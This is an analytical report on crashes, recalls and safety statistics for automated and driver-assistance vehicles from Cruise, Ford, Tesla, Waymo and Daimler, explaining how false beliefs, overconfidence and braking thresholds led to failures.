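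The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the software didn't accept the position as a place to stop. After standing still for less than a tenth of a second, the car moved off and reached 7.7 mph with the woman underneath. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the left side the whole time, but the software detected her legs only briefly and neither classified nor tracked them.

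The woman's body was holding back the car, and one rear wheel began to turn differently from the others. The software then entered what Cruise called a degraded state, a category for malfunctions of the car, which triggered an immediate stop. It never registered that a person was underneath. The car came to rest 8.8 seconds after it first hit her.

Changing labels were central to the failure in Tempe, but in the Cruise crash they made no difference after the impact, because Cruise's software responded to a collision with anything other than a vehicle as if it had hit a pedestrian. The software got the pedestrian's position wrong. Its tracking had been inconsistent just before the impact, which was a good reason to doubt that position. Yet it acted only on its conclusion that this was a side impact, and started a manoeuvre that was dangerous if that conclusion was wrong.

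Moving by mistake was far more dangerous than staying still by mistake. If the car had stayed still after a real side impact, it would have blocked a lane until help came, but moving with a person underneath could kill her. By the reasoning behind the action threshold, even a small chance that she was in front of the car or under it should have kept it still. Exponent noted that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would have investigated before driving on.

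Cruise recalled the collision software in all 950 copies of its driverless system and developed an update that it said would have kept the car still. From past driving data and simulations, it estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles by the time of the crash. If the estimate is right, the chance of at least one such collision in that distance was between 5% and 39%. The crash is compatible with Cruise's estimate but does little to narrow the range.

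### Ford BlueCruise in San Antonio and Philadelphia, 2024

BlueCruise, Ford's partly automated driving system, steers and controls speed on suitable highways. Drivers can take their hands off the wheel but must keep watching the road. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reconstructs two night-time crashes in which Fords using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles. In San Antonio, a Ford travelling at 74.7 mph hit a Honda stopped in the centre lane and killed its driver. Eight days later, in Philadelphia, another Ford hit two stopped cars at 72.4 mph and killed both of their drivers. Neither the Fords nor the people driving them braked or steered away.

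Two functions might have slowed the cars. One was adaptive cruise control, the part of BlueCruise that manages speed in normal driving. Ford had designed it not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car was traveling above 65 mph, even if it detected them. A vehicle counted as stationary if the sensors had never registered it moving. Ford was concerned that the system might mistake signs, overpasses or bridge supports for stopped vehicles and brake suddenly, endangering the traffic behind.

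Those concerns are reasonable, because at higher speeds the system has to detect obstacles from further away, where it makes more mistakes. But hitting a stationary vehicle also does more harm at higher speeds. A rule that ignores all stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph applies however strong the evidence is, which amounts to setting the action threshold too high for any probability to reach.

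The other function, automatic emergency braking, had no such speed limit for vehicles. To brake, it required strong agreement between radar and camera, which meant the top level on a confidence scale from 0 to 5. Ford told the NTSB that it wouldn't expect current systems of this kind to reach that level for a stationary vehicle under conditions like these.

In Philadelphia, the car recorded what it detected in the last two seconds before impact. It first registered a moving vehicle 71 metres ahead and to the right, probably a Hyundai that had just swerved around the stopped cars. From 1.6 to 0.6 seconds before impact, it registered no vehicle ahead. At 0.4 seconds, it registered a stationary vehicle 15 metres away, with a confidence of 0. The camera system detected no threat, so the NTSB thinks this detection most likely came from the radar. In the last 0.2 seconds, the software requested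 a warning for the driver, too late to help even if she received it.

An image from the car's front camera, taken one second before impact, shows a car about 100 feet ahead and what looks like a person standing next to it. The software had registered no vehicle at that moment, so the image confirms that this was a missed object.

The moving Hyundai also had a confidence score of 0 even though it was really there, so the score was probably not just an estimate of whether a vehicle existed. The NTSB interprets a score of 0 as low confidence that the object was a threat. Without knowing how often objects with each score turn out to be real threats, we can't tell whether the system was well calibrated.

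Accepting weaker evidence 0.4 seconds before impact would have made little difference, because even with immediate full braking at 9.8 m/s², the car would have hit the stopped vehicle at about 62 mph. If the software had recognised the vehicle in the camera image and braked one second before impact, the speed would have been about 45 mph. These simplified figures ignore the time brakes take to reach full force, but they suggest that late detection was a bigger problem in Philadelphia than the demand for high confidence. The recording is too short to show when the Hyundai moved out of the way, so we don't know how long the stopped cars had been in view.

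Braking can reduce injuries even when it can't prevent a crash. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph, as in San Antonio, would hit a stationary vehicle at about 39 mph if it braked fully from 146 feet away. According to a study of US crashes that the NTSB cites, this would lower the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision from about 76% to less than 1%. Those figures would not apply to someone standing on the road, as one of the men killed in Philadelphia was. A new federal standard, which most new cars must meet by September 2029, requires emergency braking to avoid hitting stationary vehicles at up to 62 mph and to activate at up to about 90 mph.

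Much less is known about what the car in San Antonio had detected. Its BlueCruise module recorded nothing about the crash, possibly because the module lost power. Data from other modules show that emergency braking was switched on and that the car never requested it. The data don't show whether the software missed the Honda or detected it without enough confidence to act.

The Fords' software also misjudged their drivers' attention. A camera on the steering column tracked where each driver was looking, and the software issued an alert after five seconds of looking away from the road. A 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. In San Antonio, the driver spent most of the last five seconds looking at the navigation screen, with brief glances at the road. The software still classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

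In Philadelphia, Ford's driver-monitoring system wrongly classified the driver as attentive, with high confidence, because her eyes were directed forwards. A picture from the system's camera shows her holding what looks like a phone above the steering wheel. The NTSB estimated that her blood alcohol was about twice the legal limit, but Ford had not designed the system to detect impairment.

Ford's adaptive cruise control ignored stationary vehicles above 65 mph, and the design assumed that the driver would watch for them. Ford's manual warned drivers to keep their eyes on the road but did not specifically tell them about this limit. The software then judged with some confidence that the driver was watching. Misjudging the driver's attention is a serious weakness in a system that depends on the driver to notice what it misses or ignores.

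The NTSB named the drivers' failure to respond as the probable cause of both crashes, and attributed it partly to overreliance on the automation. In San Antonio, the driver had received two alerts for looking away in the half minute before the crash, and the evidence suggested that he understood the system's limits. In Philadelphia, alcohol and speeding make it harder to judge how much the automation contributed to the driver's inattention. The speed limit there was 45 mph because of roadworks, and Ford's system had allowed her to drive about 27 mph faster. At 45 mph, the rule about stationary vehicles would not have applied, and the NTSB concluded that the car would have been more likely to warn her sooner or make the crash less severe.

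### Waymo in Santa Monica, 2026

A collision can also happen without a perception error. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the child got out of a queued car and hurried across the road between that car and a large vehicle in front of it. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph, braked but still hit her, causing minor injuries.

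The NTSB had not completed its investigation by September 2026. Its account does not include two times that matter for judging the car's perception: when the software first detected the child and when the car started to brake. A car braking at 7 m/s² from 17 mph takes about 4 metres and just over a second to stop. A child running at 3 m/s covers more than 3 metres in that time. The car could therefore have hit her even if it recognised her as soon as she came into view. It could also have recognised her late, or failed to slow down enough for a place where children were likely to appear.

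### From single crashes to general conclusions

Crash investigations can distinguish causes that look the same from outside. In both Tempe and Philadelphia, witnesses would have seen a car fail to brake in time. The recordings show that Uber's car had tracked the woman for more than five seconds but predicted the wrong path, while the Ford registered no vehicle ahead for most of the last two seconds before the crash. Investigators can also use the sequence of events to test a proposed fix, as in the Tempe calculation involving Uber's one-second delay.

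How much investigators can learn depends on what the company recorded and is willing to share. No US rule required Ford to record how BlueCruise was working. Cruise blacked out much of Exponent's technical analysis to protect business information, so outsiders can't check how the software weighed the evidence about the woman's position. The day after the crash, Cruise staff tried to show several authorities the full video, but poor internet connections may have kept some officials from seeing it, and in most of the meetings the staff didn't mention the dragging. A law firm hired by Cruise found no proof that the company meant to mislead officials, but called its approach to them fundamentally flawed.

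A few investigated crashes can't establish how common a fault is. Uber's test cars had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times before the fatal crash, but we would also need to know how often someone had crossed in front of the cars outside a crosswalk and how the software had responded.

Even counts of reported crashes can mislead, because manufacturers differ in how they find out about crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post in an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Ford reported 35 incidents involving partly automated driving to the government, while Tesla reported 2,439. The NTSB suspects that much of this gap comes from differences in how well the companies' cars transmit crash data. Tesla learned of most of its incidents from transmitted data, whereas Ford had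 not designed its data collection to detect them.

Crash investigations also leave out the cases in which a rule that limits braking worked. Uber delayed emergency braking and Ford ignored some stationary vehicles to avoid false alarms. The investigations cover cases where the hazard was real, so they don't show how often the same rules kept a car from braking hard for a sign or a shadow, or whether any of those stops would have caused a crash. Anyone who judged the rules only by these reports would always conclude that the cars should brake more readily.

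Uber's earlier records hint at the opposite danger, that a car will brake for an object that isn't there. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, its test cars were involved in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. In 25 of these, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. Some of the test cars may have braked for phantom objects, but the NTSB gives only the type of collision, not what the software detected at the time. Crash investigations also miss cases where a car brakes for a phantom object and nothing hits it.

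## Defect investigations and recalls

The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, collects drivers' complaints about needless braking, even when there was no crash. Its defects office looks for patterns across all vehicles of a given type. It begins with a preliminary evaluation and can upgrade it to a more detailed engineering analysis. Manufacturers can also recall vehicles voluntarily, and must then describe the defect to NHTSA. When the defect is in driving software, the remedy is often an update or a restriction on where the vehicles may drive.

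Some of these files cover a few thousand vehicles and others millions, but they give much less detail about each event than the NTSB's crash reports. Few of them show what the software believed, so readers often have to infer whether the problem was a false belief, unfounded confidence or a planner fault.

### Braking for nothing in cars and trucks

From February 2022 to June 2026, NHTSA investigated phantom braking in Teslas. It has also received reports of a similar error in Daimler's Freightliner and Western Star trucks. According to NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025), the trucks' emergency braking system may misidentify an object and command an unexpected stop.

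| | Tesla cars | Daimler trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Model years | 2021–2022 | 2017–2022 |
| Vehicles | 695,000 | About 250,000 |
| Reports, without duplicates | 25,900 | 347 |
| Reports per 1,000 vehicles | 37 | 1.4 |
| Reports involving a crash | 0 | 24 |
| Function that braked | Adaptive cruise control, alone or within Autopilot or Full Self-Driving | Automatic emergency braking |
| Outcome | Closed in June 2026 without a recall | Engineering analysis opened in October 2025 |

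Tesla owners reported far more events per vehicle, yet NHTSA identified no collisions among them. Trucking companies may not bother to report mild events, which would make braking events in trucks look more dangerous than they are. Counting crashes per vehicle avoids that problem. At the trucks' rate, the 695,000 Teslas would have had about 67 crashes. Trucks cover many more miles, but even if each truck had driven ten times as far as each car, we would expect about seven crashes among the Teslas. The chance of seeing none would then be roughly 1 in 800. The difference in consequences is probably real, unless Tesla and NHTSA failed to connect crashes with the braking that caused them.

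One likely reason is how much speed the vehicles lose. Suppose two vehicles are travelling at 65 mph (29 metres per second), and the driver behind copies whatever the vehicle in front does, 1.5 seconds later. The gap between them then shrinks by 1.5 seconds times the speed lost:

| Speed lost by the vehicle in front | Reduction in the gap |
|---|---|
| 5 mph | 3 metres |
| 15 mph | 10 metres |
| 65 mph (a full stop) | 44 metres |

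A driver following one second behind has a gap of 29 metres, which is plenty if a Tesla slows by the typical 10 to 20 mph but too little if it stops completely. None of the cars in the complaints came to a complete stop, and Tesla drivers could cut the slowdown short by pressing the accelerator.

Daimler told NHTSA that the vast majority of its trucks' false activations were brief and slowed the truck by only 5 mph. That is consistent with 24 crashes if a minority of activations were much more severe. The average slowdown is a poor measure of the danger when a few hard stops cause most of the harm. The crash figures are rough. NHTSA's file lists one report with a fatality but zero deaths, and 13 reports with injuries but only eight injuries.

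The comparison also involves two different functions. The Tesla investigation excluded automatic emergency braking, which works separately from cruise control in those cars, so it doesn't show whether Tesla's emergency braking also reacts to phantom objects or how dangerous that would be.

The Teslas' needless braking did less harm than the trucks' worst stops, so the Teslas could reasonably brake on weaker evidence than the trucks. Neither file shows how often the same evidence came from a real obstacle, so we can't tell whether the software was overconfident.

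Some trucks of the same models and years had Wabco's OnGuard emergency braking system instead of Daimler's Detroit Assurance, and NHTSA found a significantly lower rate of claims for them. Three versions of Detroit Assurance had similar rates. The trucks were otherwise alike, so the difference probably comes from the braking systems rather than the roads or drivers. But OnGuard might produce fewer false alarms either because it recognises objects better or because it requires more evidence before braking. If it requires more evidence, it would also miss more real obstacles, and the file contains no count of missed obstacles.

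### Radar and updates

In mid-2021, Tesla stopped using radar alongside cameras and began relying on cameras alone. NHTSA found that some of the phantom braking in Tesla's complaint and field data coincided with this change. A plausible explanation is that a shadow can look like an obstacle to a camera but reflects no radar signal, so radar can provide evidence that the camera is wrong. However, radar also produces false alarms, and requiring both sensors to agree can make a car ignore real obstacles, as in the Ford crashes. The timing supports the view that removing radar contributed to the phantom braking, but it doesn't rule out other software changes from the same period as the cause.

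The second change came in February and March 2022, when Tesla released two updates aimed at unexpected slowdowns. Complaints then fell more slowly than one would expect if those updates had solved the problem. NHTSA had received 314 complaints by the day it opened the investigation and 1,182 by the time it closed it. About 800 of them, or two-thirds of the total, arrived between mid-February 2022 and the end of 2023, though some may describe older events. Complaints eventually fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Later updates may have contributed to the decline, or owners may have grown used to the braking and stopped complaining.

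Even if the updates worked, we don't know which fault they repaired. Tesla could have trained the software to recognise shadows, which would correct a false belief, or raised the threshold of evidence at which the planner slows the car. Either change would reduce phantom braking, so we can't identify the fix from a count of complaints about needless braking. But a higher threshold would also delay or prevent some braking for real objects.

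NHTSA closed the case because the demonstrated hazard to drivers was low, but said that the closure was not a finding that no safety defect exists.

A complete stop in traffic is more dangerous than a slowdown. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal US crashes involving Teslas that were stationary in live lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons they had stopped from its public crash reports. The cars may have stopped because of phantom objects, a fault, or an unresponsive driver, so these crashes can't be counted as perception errors.

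### Cameras that don't notice they are blinded

A more serious investigation concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) in sun glare, fog and airborne dust. NHTSA identified nine crashes, one fatal, before it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in March 2026. When Tesla removed radar, it introduced a degradation detection system, which is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system either gave no warning or gave one only immediately before impact, leaving the driver little or no time to react.

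In several of these crashes, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, and so held a false belief about the road. The alleged defect, however, is a false belief about how well the system can see, which leads to unfounded confidence in all the data from its cameras.

An example shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a vehicle is ahead, and the detector reports nothing. In clear weather, it misses 1% of vehicles, and in glare it misses 60%. If it never reports vehicles that aren't there, the chance that a vehicle is ahead after all is

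$$\frac{0.2\times 0.01}{0.2\times 0.01+0.8}\approx 0.25\%\ \text{in clear weather},\qquad \frac{0.2\times 0.6}{0.2\times 0.6+0.8}\approx 13\%\ \text{in glare}.$$

When the camera shows an empty road, the road is about 50 times as likely to be blocked in glare as without it. A system that doesn't detect the glare will treat the road as 99.75% likely to be clear, when the right figure is 87%. Even with a good rule for when to slow down, it might keep going, because the probability it feeds into the rule is wrong.

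Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to the government and seven months after the crash itself. Tesla's own analysis was that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it installed. This is weak evidence that the update fixes the problem, because "affected" doesn't mean prevented, and the analysis gives no reason to think the update would have helped in the other six.

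Tesla has also announced a technique called direct photon counting, which it says eliminates the loss of vision caused by glare. If it works, it would fix the perception problem, and the warning system would have fewer failures to detect. When NHTSA upgraded the investigation, it did not know when Tesla had deployed the technique or in which cars.

The engineering analysis (EA26002) covers about 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million in the preliminary evaluation. According to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report, an engineering analysis is the last stage before NHTSA closes a case or pushes for a recall. On 2 July 2026, the agency sent Tesla 24 requests for information, with responses due by 12 August. NHTSA does not appear to have announced an outcome by early December.

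In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to how well Tesla understood the limits of relying on cameras. The document isn't public, and its title alone doesn't establish that Tesla knew the cars were unsafe without radar.

NHTSA also mentions in the request that Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. A softer alert makes false alarms less annoying, but drivers may also miss a correct warning. NHTSA asks for any studies behind the change, the confidence value at which each alert appears, and how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility after the conditions first come into view.

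In another request, which connects the two Tesla investigations, NHTSA asks what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more real hazards. Tesla would have to provide counts of correct detections, false alarms and misses. Those counts could show whether Tesla made FSD better at telling real hazards from false ones or just less likely to brake.

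Drivers' confidence also matters, because they are supposed to take over when the cameras fail. NHTSA says the circumstances of the crashes indicate that drivers may not have known the system was impaired or that they had to intervene. It asks Tesla to check 15 public statements about FSD against what the system can do. In one of them, Tesla's chief executive Elon Musk wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions", which would give a driver who believed it little reason to watch more closely when the sun is low.

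### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's recall reports, which the company wrote itself, come closer to describing what the software believed. Waymo owns all the affected cars, so it can apply a remedy without waiting for other owners.

| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Stopped for school buses, then drove on too early | Software update in November 2025 |
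| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for flooded lanes but didn't stop | Restrictions on where and when they drive, with a final remedy in development |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | Software update by 29 June |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving, with a final remedy in development |

The flood recall comes closest to a pure planner fault, because the car's action didn't fit a belief that was correct but limited. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) places the event in San Antonio. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going.

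Slowing down helps much less with deep water than with a possible pedestrian, because water can stall a slow car or carry it away. The car needs to stop if a closer look doesn't show whether the water is passable. Stopping on a fast road risks a collision from behind. But even if that risk made stopping 20 times as harmful as braking on an empty road, and driving into the water were 1,000 times as harmful, the car should still stop whenever the chance that the water is impassable is above 2%. Waymo doesn't give the probability that its software assigned, so the software may also have been wrongly confident that the water was shallow.

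Waymo's interim remedy uses weather-related restrictions and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that are likely to flood. This can prevent dangerous encounters with floodwater without improving the car's judgement. Waymo does not appear to have announced a final remedy.

The school-bus recall involved both a false belief and a bad priority. US drivers generally have to stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars try not to block buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. After that, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars waiting for a school bus sometimes concluded that they were blocking it and drove on to clear the road.

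The cars had detected the bus, and the rule about blocking it had not caused this behaviour before. The new predictions triggered the rule where it should never have applied. Waymo fixed this by changing the priority, so that a car that should be waiting for a bus no longer moves out of its way. This was sensible, because the software will sometimes misjudge a bus's intentions however well Waymo trains it, and waiting too long does little harm. Cruise's collision software also erred on the more harmful side when it moved the car after hitting a pedestrian.

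Waymo reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions from this behaviour. It added that the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. That reduces the danger, but a child who steps out from behind a bus may become visible too late for any car to stop.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the known violations came after it, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Violations could still have become much less frequent, because the faulty software was in wide use for about two months and about a year has passed since the update. At a constant rate, around six in seven violations would have come after it. But Waymo's cars do still pass stopped school buses, perhaps for reasons other than the one the company described.

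### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo has had the same difficulty with freeway construction. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs that they hadn't recognised. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the May events to the cars failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The Phoenix cars therefore falsely believed that the ramp was open, but the Bay Area cars may have recognised the closure and entered anyway, for example to avoid another vehicle.

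Waymo's update addressed both possibilities. It improved how cars recognize construction zones and gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards. It also made cars slow down when they detect that they may be in one, so they can act before they are sure. By the end of June, all of Waymo's driverless vehicles had the update, and freeway rides had resumed.

The problem returned between 1 October and 6 November, when Waymo recorded eight more closed-lane events, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 6 November, Waymo updated the software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three cars drove into freeway lanes that cones marked as closed. The next day, on another freeway, a Waymo car briefly used the shoulder to try to pass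 police who were deliberately slowing traffic.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It had concluded that the cars posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" despite earlier corrective measures (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway driving in all its markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo said none of the closed-lane events in the November recall caused a collision or an injury.

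The figures are compatible with a big improvement after the June update or none. There were 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. Adjusted for the larger fleet, the rate fell by about 30%. But the first 13 entries happened on only three days. When many cars run the same software, one badly marked closure can cause the same error in several of them in a row, so these entries are closer to three independent observations than to 13. Waymo also restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, and the number of freeway miles in each period isn't public.

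Waymo filed another recall in November, over its cars' behavior at intersections where people direct traffic by hand. The recall came after a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions until something temporarily hid the officer from view, according to Claims Journal. The software apparently stopped treating the instruction as valid when it could no longer detect the officer. Uber's software similarly discarded evidence when an object's label changed. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

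### Biases in complaints and recalls

Complaints depend on publicity as well as on how cars behave. NHTSA noted that complaints about Tesla's phantom braking coincided with a Tesla recall in 2021, the opening of the investigation and several news stories. In the first 47 days of 2022, the total rose from 99 to 314, or by almost five complaints a day, compared with at most 1.6 a day in the last two months of 2021. The cars are unlikely to have become three times as bad within weeks. Owners who see the publicity can be prompted to report old events and can learn to recognise a slowdown as a defect. Some of the rise could still reflect worse braking, because a bad software release would produce complaints and news stories at the same time.

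People also notice phantom objects much more readily than missed ones. Everyone in a car feels sudden braking on an empty road, but if the software misses a stopped vehicle and the driver brakes first, nobody may notice the error. For example, one Tesla file contains 25,900 reports of phantom braking and no crashes, while the other contains nine reports, all of them crashes.

These totals are almost no help in judging which error is more common, because the fraction of each that gets recorded is unknown. Suppose, for illustration, that owners report one in 100 phantom brakings, while a missed object is recorded only if it leads to a crash, which happens once in a million misses. The files would then represent about 2.6 million phantom brakings and nine million misses. If one miss in 10,000 led to a crash, they would represent only 90,000 misses, and phantom braking would be the more common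 error.

The manufacturers control much of the evidence. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying all crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. Daimler supplied the claim that most false activations are mild. Waymo's first three recall reports leave the field for the defect's cause blank, although their descriptions of the defect partly explain it. These companies know their systems best, but they also have an interest in describing a fault as narrow and already fixed. The problems with school buses and closed lanes came back, which is a reason to treat such descriptions as hypotheses until the cars have driven long enough to test them.

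The number of recalls is a poor measure of danger for a related reason. Waymo recalled its fleet after a single flood event with nobody on board. When NHTSA upgraded its investigation of Daimler's trucks, 347 reports and 24 crashes had not led to a recall. Waymo monitors its cars, which is how it found the first school-bus error without a citation or a complaint, and it can update them all within weeks. A company that monitors its vehicles less closely, or for which a recall is more expensive, may file fewer recalls for a worse problem.

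Differences in exposure also make fleets harder to compare. A truck on the motorway, a private car on cruise control and a robotaxi in a city meet different hazards at different rates. Dividing by the number of vehicles ignores how far they drive, and even total mileage is too coarse if the error only occurs in low sun or next to a school bus. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024. Those figures would give a crash rate per mile with FSD engaged, but a rate for glare would also require the miles driven in glare, which a system that fails to detect glare can't reliably count.

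## Disengagement reports, crash rates and requests for remote help

Complaints and recalls rarely come with the number of miles vehicles drove without a problem. Since 2014, California has required companies testing self-driving cars on its public roads to report their mileage and every disengagement, which is when the system or the person supervising it ends automated driving. Journalists and companies often treat the number of miles per disengagement as a score.

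### What California counted

The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* required companies to report a disengagement when the technology detected its own failure or when the test driver had to take over immediately for safety. Companies had to judge for themselves which takeovers were necessary for safety. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Final Statement of Reasons* describes the rule more broadly, as covering any deactivation, even a routine or precautionary one. Two companies could therefore report very different numbers for the same driving. Consumer Watchdog's *What We Can Learn About Autonomous Progress From California Disengagement Reports* warned that some companies reported events that others left out.

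For each disengagement, the company reported the type of road, who had ended automated driving and, in plain language, why. The rule didn't include a list of causes, so companies made up their own labels. In one early batch, Waymo attributed most of its disengagements to "software glitches" and dozens more to "unwanted maneuvers", "perception discrepancies" and reckless road users, according to TechYes. "Perception discrepancy" presumably means that the software misread the car's surroundings. The label doesn't distinguish phantom objects from missed ones or show how confident the software was. It may also leave out many false beliefs, because a swerve around a phantom object could be labelled an "unwanted maneuver" instead.

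Crashes are hard to classify for the same reason. In *Systems Engineering & Safety-Critical AI*, the engineering professor Missy Cummings sorts California crashes from 2022 and 2023 under perception, planning, unexpected actions by others, and being struck from behind. A car that brakes for a shadow and gets hit from behind would fit under both the first and the last.

The latest reports cover more than 9 million test miles from December 2024 to November 2025 (California DMV, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California*, 2026). That is twice the previous year's 4.5 million, which was about half the total of the year before that (California DMV, *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders*, 2025). The totals leave out most of the driving discussed so far, because companies don't have to report disengagements for cars in commercial service, such as Waymo's robotaxis,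 or for driver assistance. Tesla reported no test miles for the sixth year in a row (Goytia, *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles*, 2026).

### Miles per disengagement

The score depends little on the software, as a hypothetical example shows. Three fleets run the same software for 100,000 miles each. Two drive the same difficult streets, and the third drives easier ones.

| | Cautious test drivers | Relaxed test drivers | Relaxed drivers, easy streets |
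|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous false beliefs | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Of these, the driver notices and takes over | 90 | 60 | 12 |
| Takeovers when the car would have coped | 200 | 20 | 20 |
| Disengagements | 290 | 80 | 32 |
| Miles per disengagement | 345 | 1,250 | 3,125 |
| False beliefs that nobody notices | 10 | 40 | 8 |

On the difficult streets, the software scores almost four times as well with relaxed drivers as with cautious ones, but the relaxed drivers miss four times as many dangerous errors. The score improves again on the easy streets, with the same software. The bottom row matters most for this report, but no company can fill it in from its disengagement reports, because a confident error that nobody notices doesn't lead to a disengagement.

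Developers have long made similar objections. In 2020 they told Reuters that the reports did not accurately measure technical progress, according to FenderBender's *Self-Driving Car Startups Question Data Mandate* (2020). Engineers may also disengage a system on purpose to test it. The DMV says it did not design the reports for comparing companies.

Trends within one company are more useful than comparisons between companies, because definitions and training probably vary less within a company from year to year. Nuro, which is working with Uber on a robotaxi service, reported 103 disengagements in 210,544 miles in 2024 and 244 in 157,561 miles in 2025. Its average fell from 2,044 miles per disengagement to 646, which the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog presents as a sharp decline. At the 2024 rate, Nuro would have had about 77 disengagements in 2025, so chance can't explain the difference.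 But Nuro may have moved to harder streets, tested new vehicles or told its drivers to take over sooner, so the change doesn't prove that its software got worse.

The descriptions can help choose between these explanations. Who ended the automated driving also matters. When the system hands over control, it has detected a problem, so the event is evidence of doubt. When a test driver takes over because of a perception discrepancy, the system may have been about to act on a false belief it did not doubt. A rise in such takeovers on the same roads would be a reason for concern. Engineers can replay the recorded scene in simulation to check whether the car would have hit anything if the driver had waited.

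### The new California rules

California has dropped the disengagement reports. The DMV published draft rules in April 2025 and revised them in December and January. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the rules' approval on 28 April. Officials concluded that the reports had not given "meaningful safety insights".

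A narrower category replaces disengagement reports, requiring companies to report when a test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation keeps the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. This excludes many takeovers by drivers who were only being cautious. It may also exclude some of the best evidence of confident error, because a company could argue that nothing malfunctioned when its software worked as designed but predicted the wrong path for a pedestrian, as Uber's did in Tempe.

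Other new reports, which the DMV listed in February, might catch some of these errors. They cover traffic violations noted by police, driverless cars that become immobilized, and hard braking during tests. A braking event counts if the car loses at least 3 m/s of speed while slowing at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. Many phantom slowdowns are too gentle to count. A car that loses 15 mph in two seconds, like those in the Tesla complaints, slows at about 3.4 m/s². The count would also combine braking for phantom objects with braking that prevented a crash.

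### Waymo's crash rates

Crashes are harder to overlook than false beliefs, and their rate can be compared with that of human drivers. Waymo's latest figures cover 271 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its cars with average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas, and counts crashes regardless of fault.

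The published reductions also imply rough crash counts. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, a reduction of 55 crashes. Human drivers would therefore have had about 58, and Waymo had about three. The intervals in the table are estimates from such counts. These estimates assume that the human rate is known exactly and that crashes are independent, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

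| Type of crash | Miles | Expected for humans | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 271 million | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment | 271 million | 435 | 78 | 82% | 78% to 86% |
| Any injury | 271 million | 1,026 | 185 | 82% | 79% to 84% |

An earlier peer-reviewed study covered 56 million miles and found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. If the table's rate for human drivers applies here, they would have had about 12 serious crashes over that distance, and Waymo about two. The interval for the reduction then runs from roughly 40% to 98%, so the rise from 85% to 95% could be chance rather than a sign that the cars became safer.

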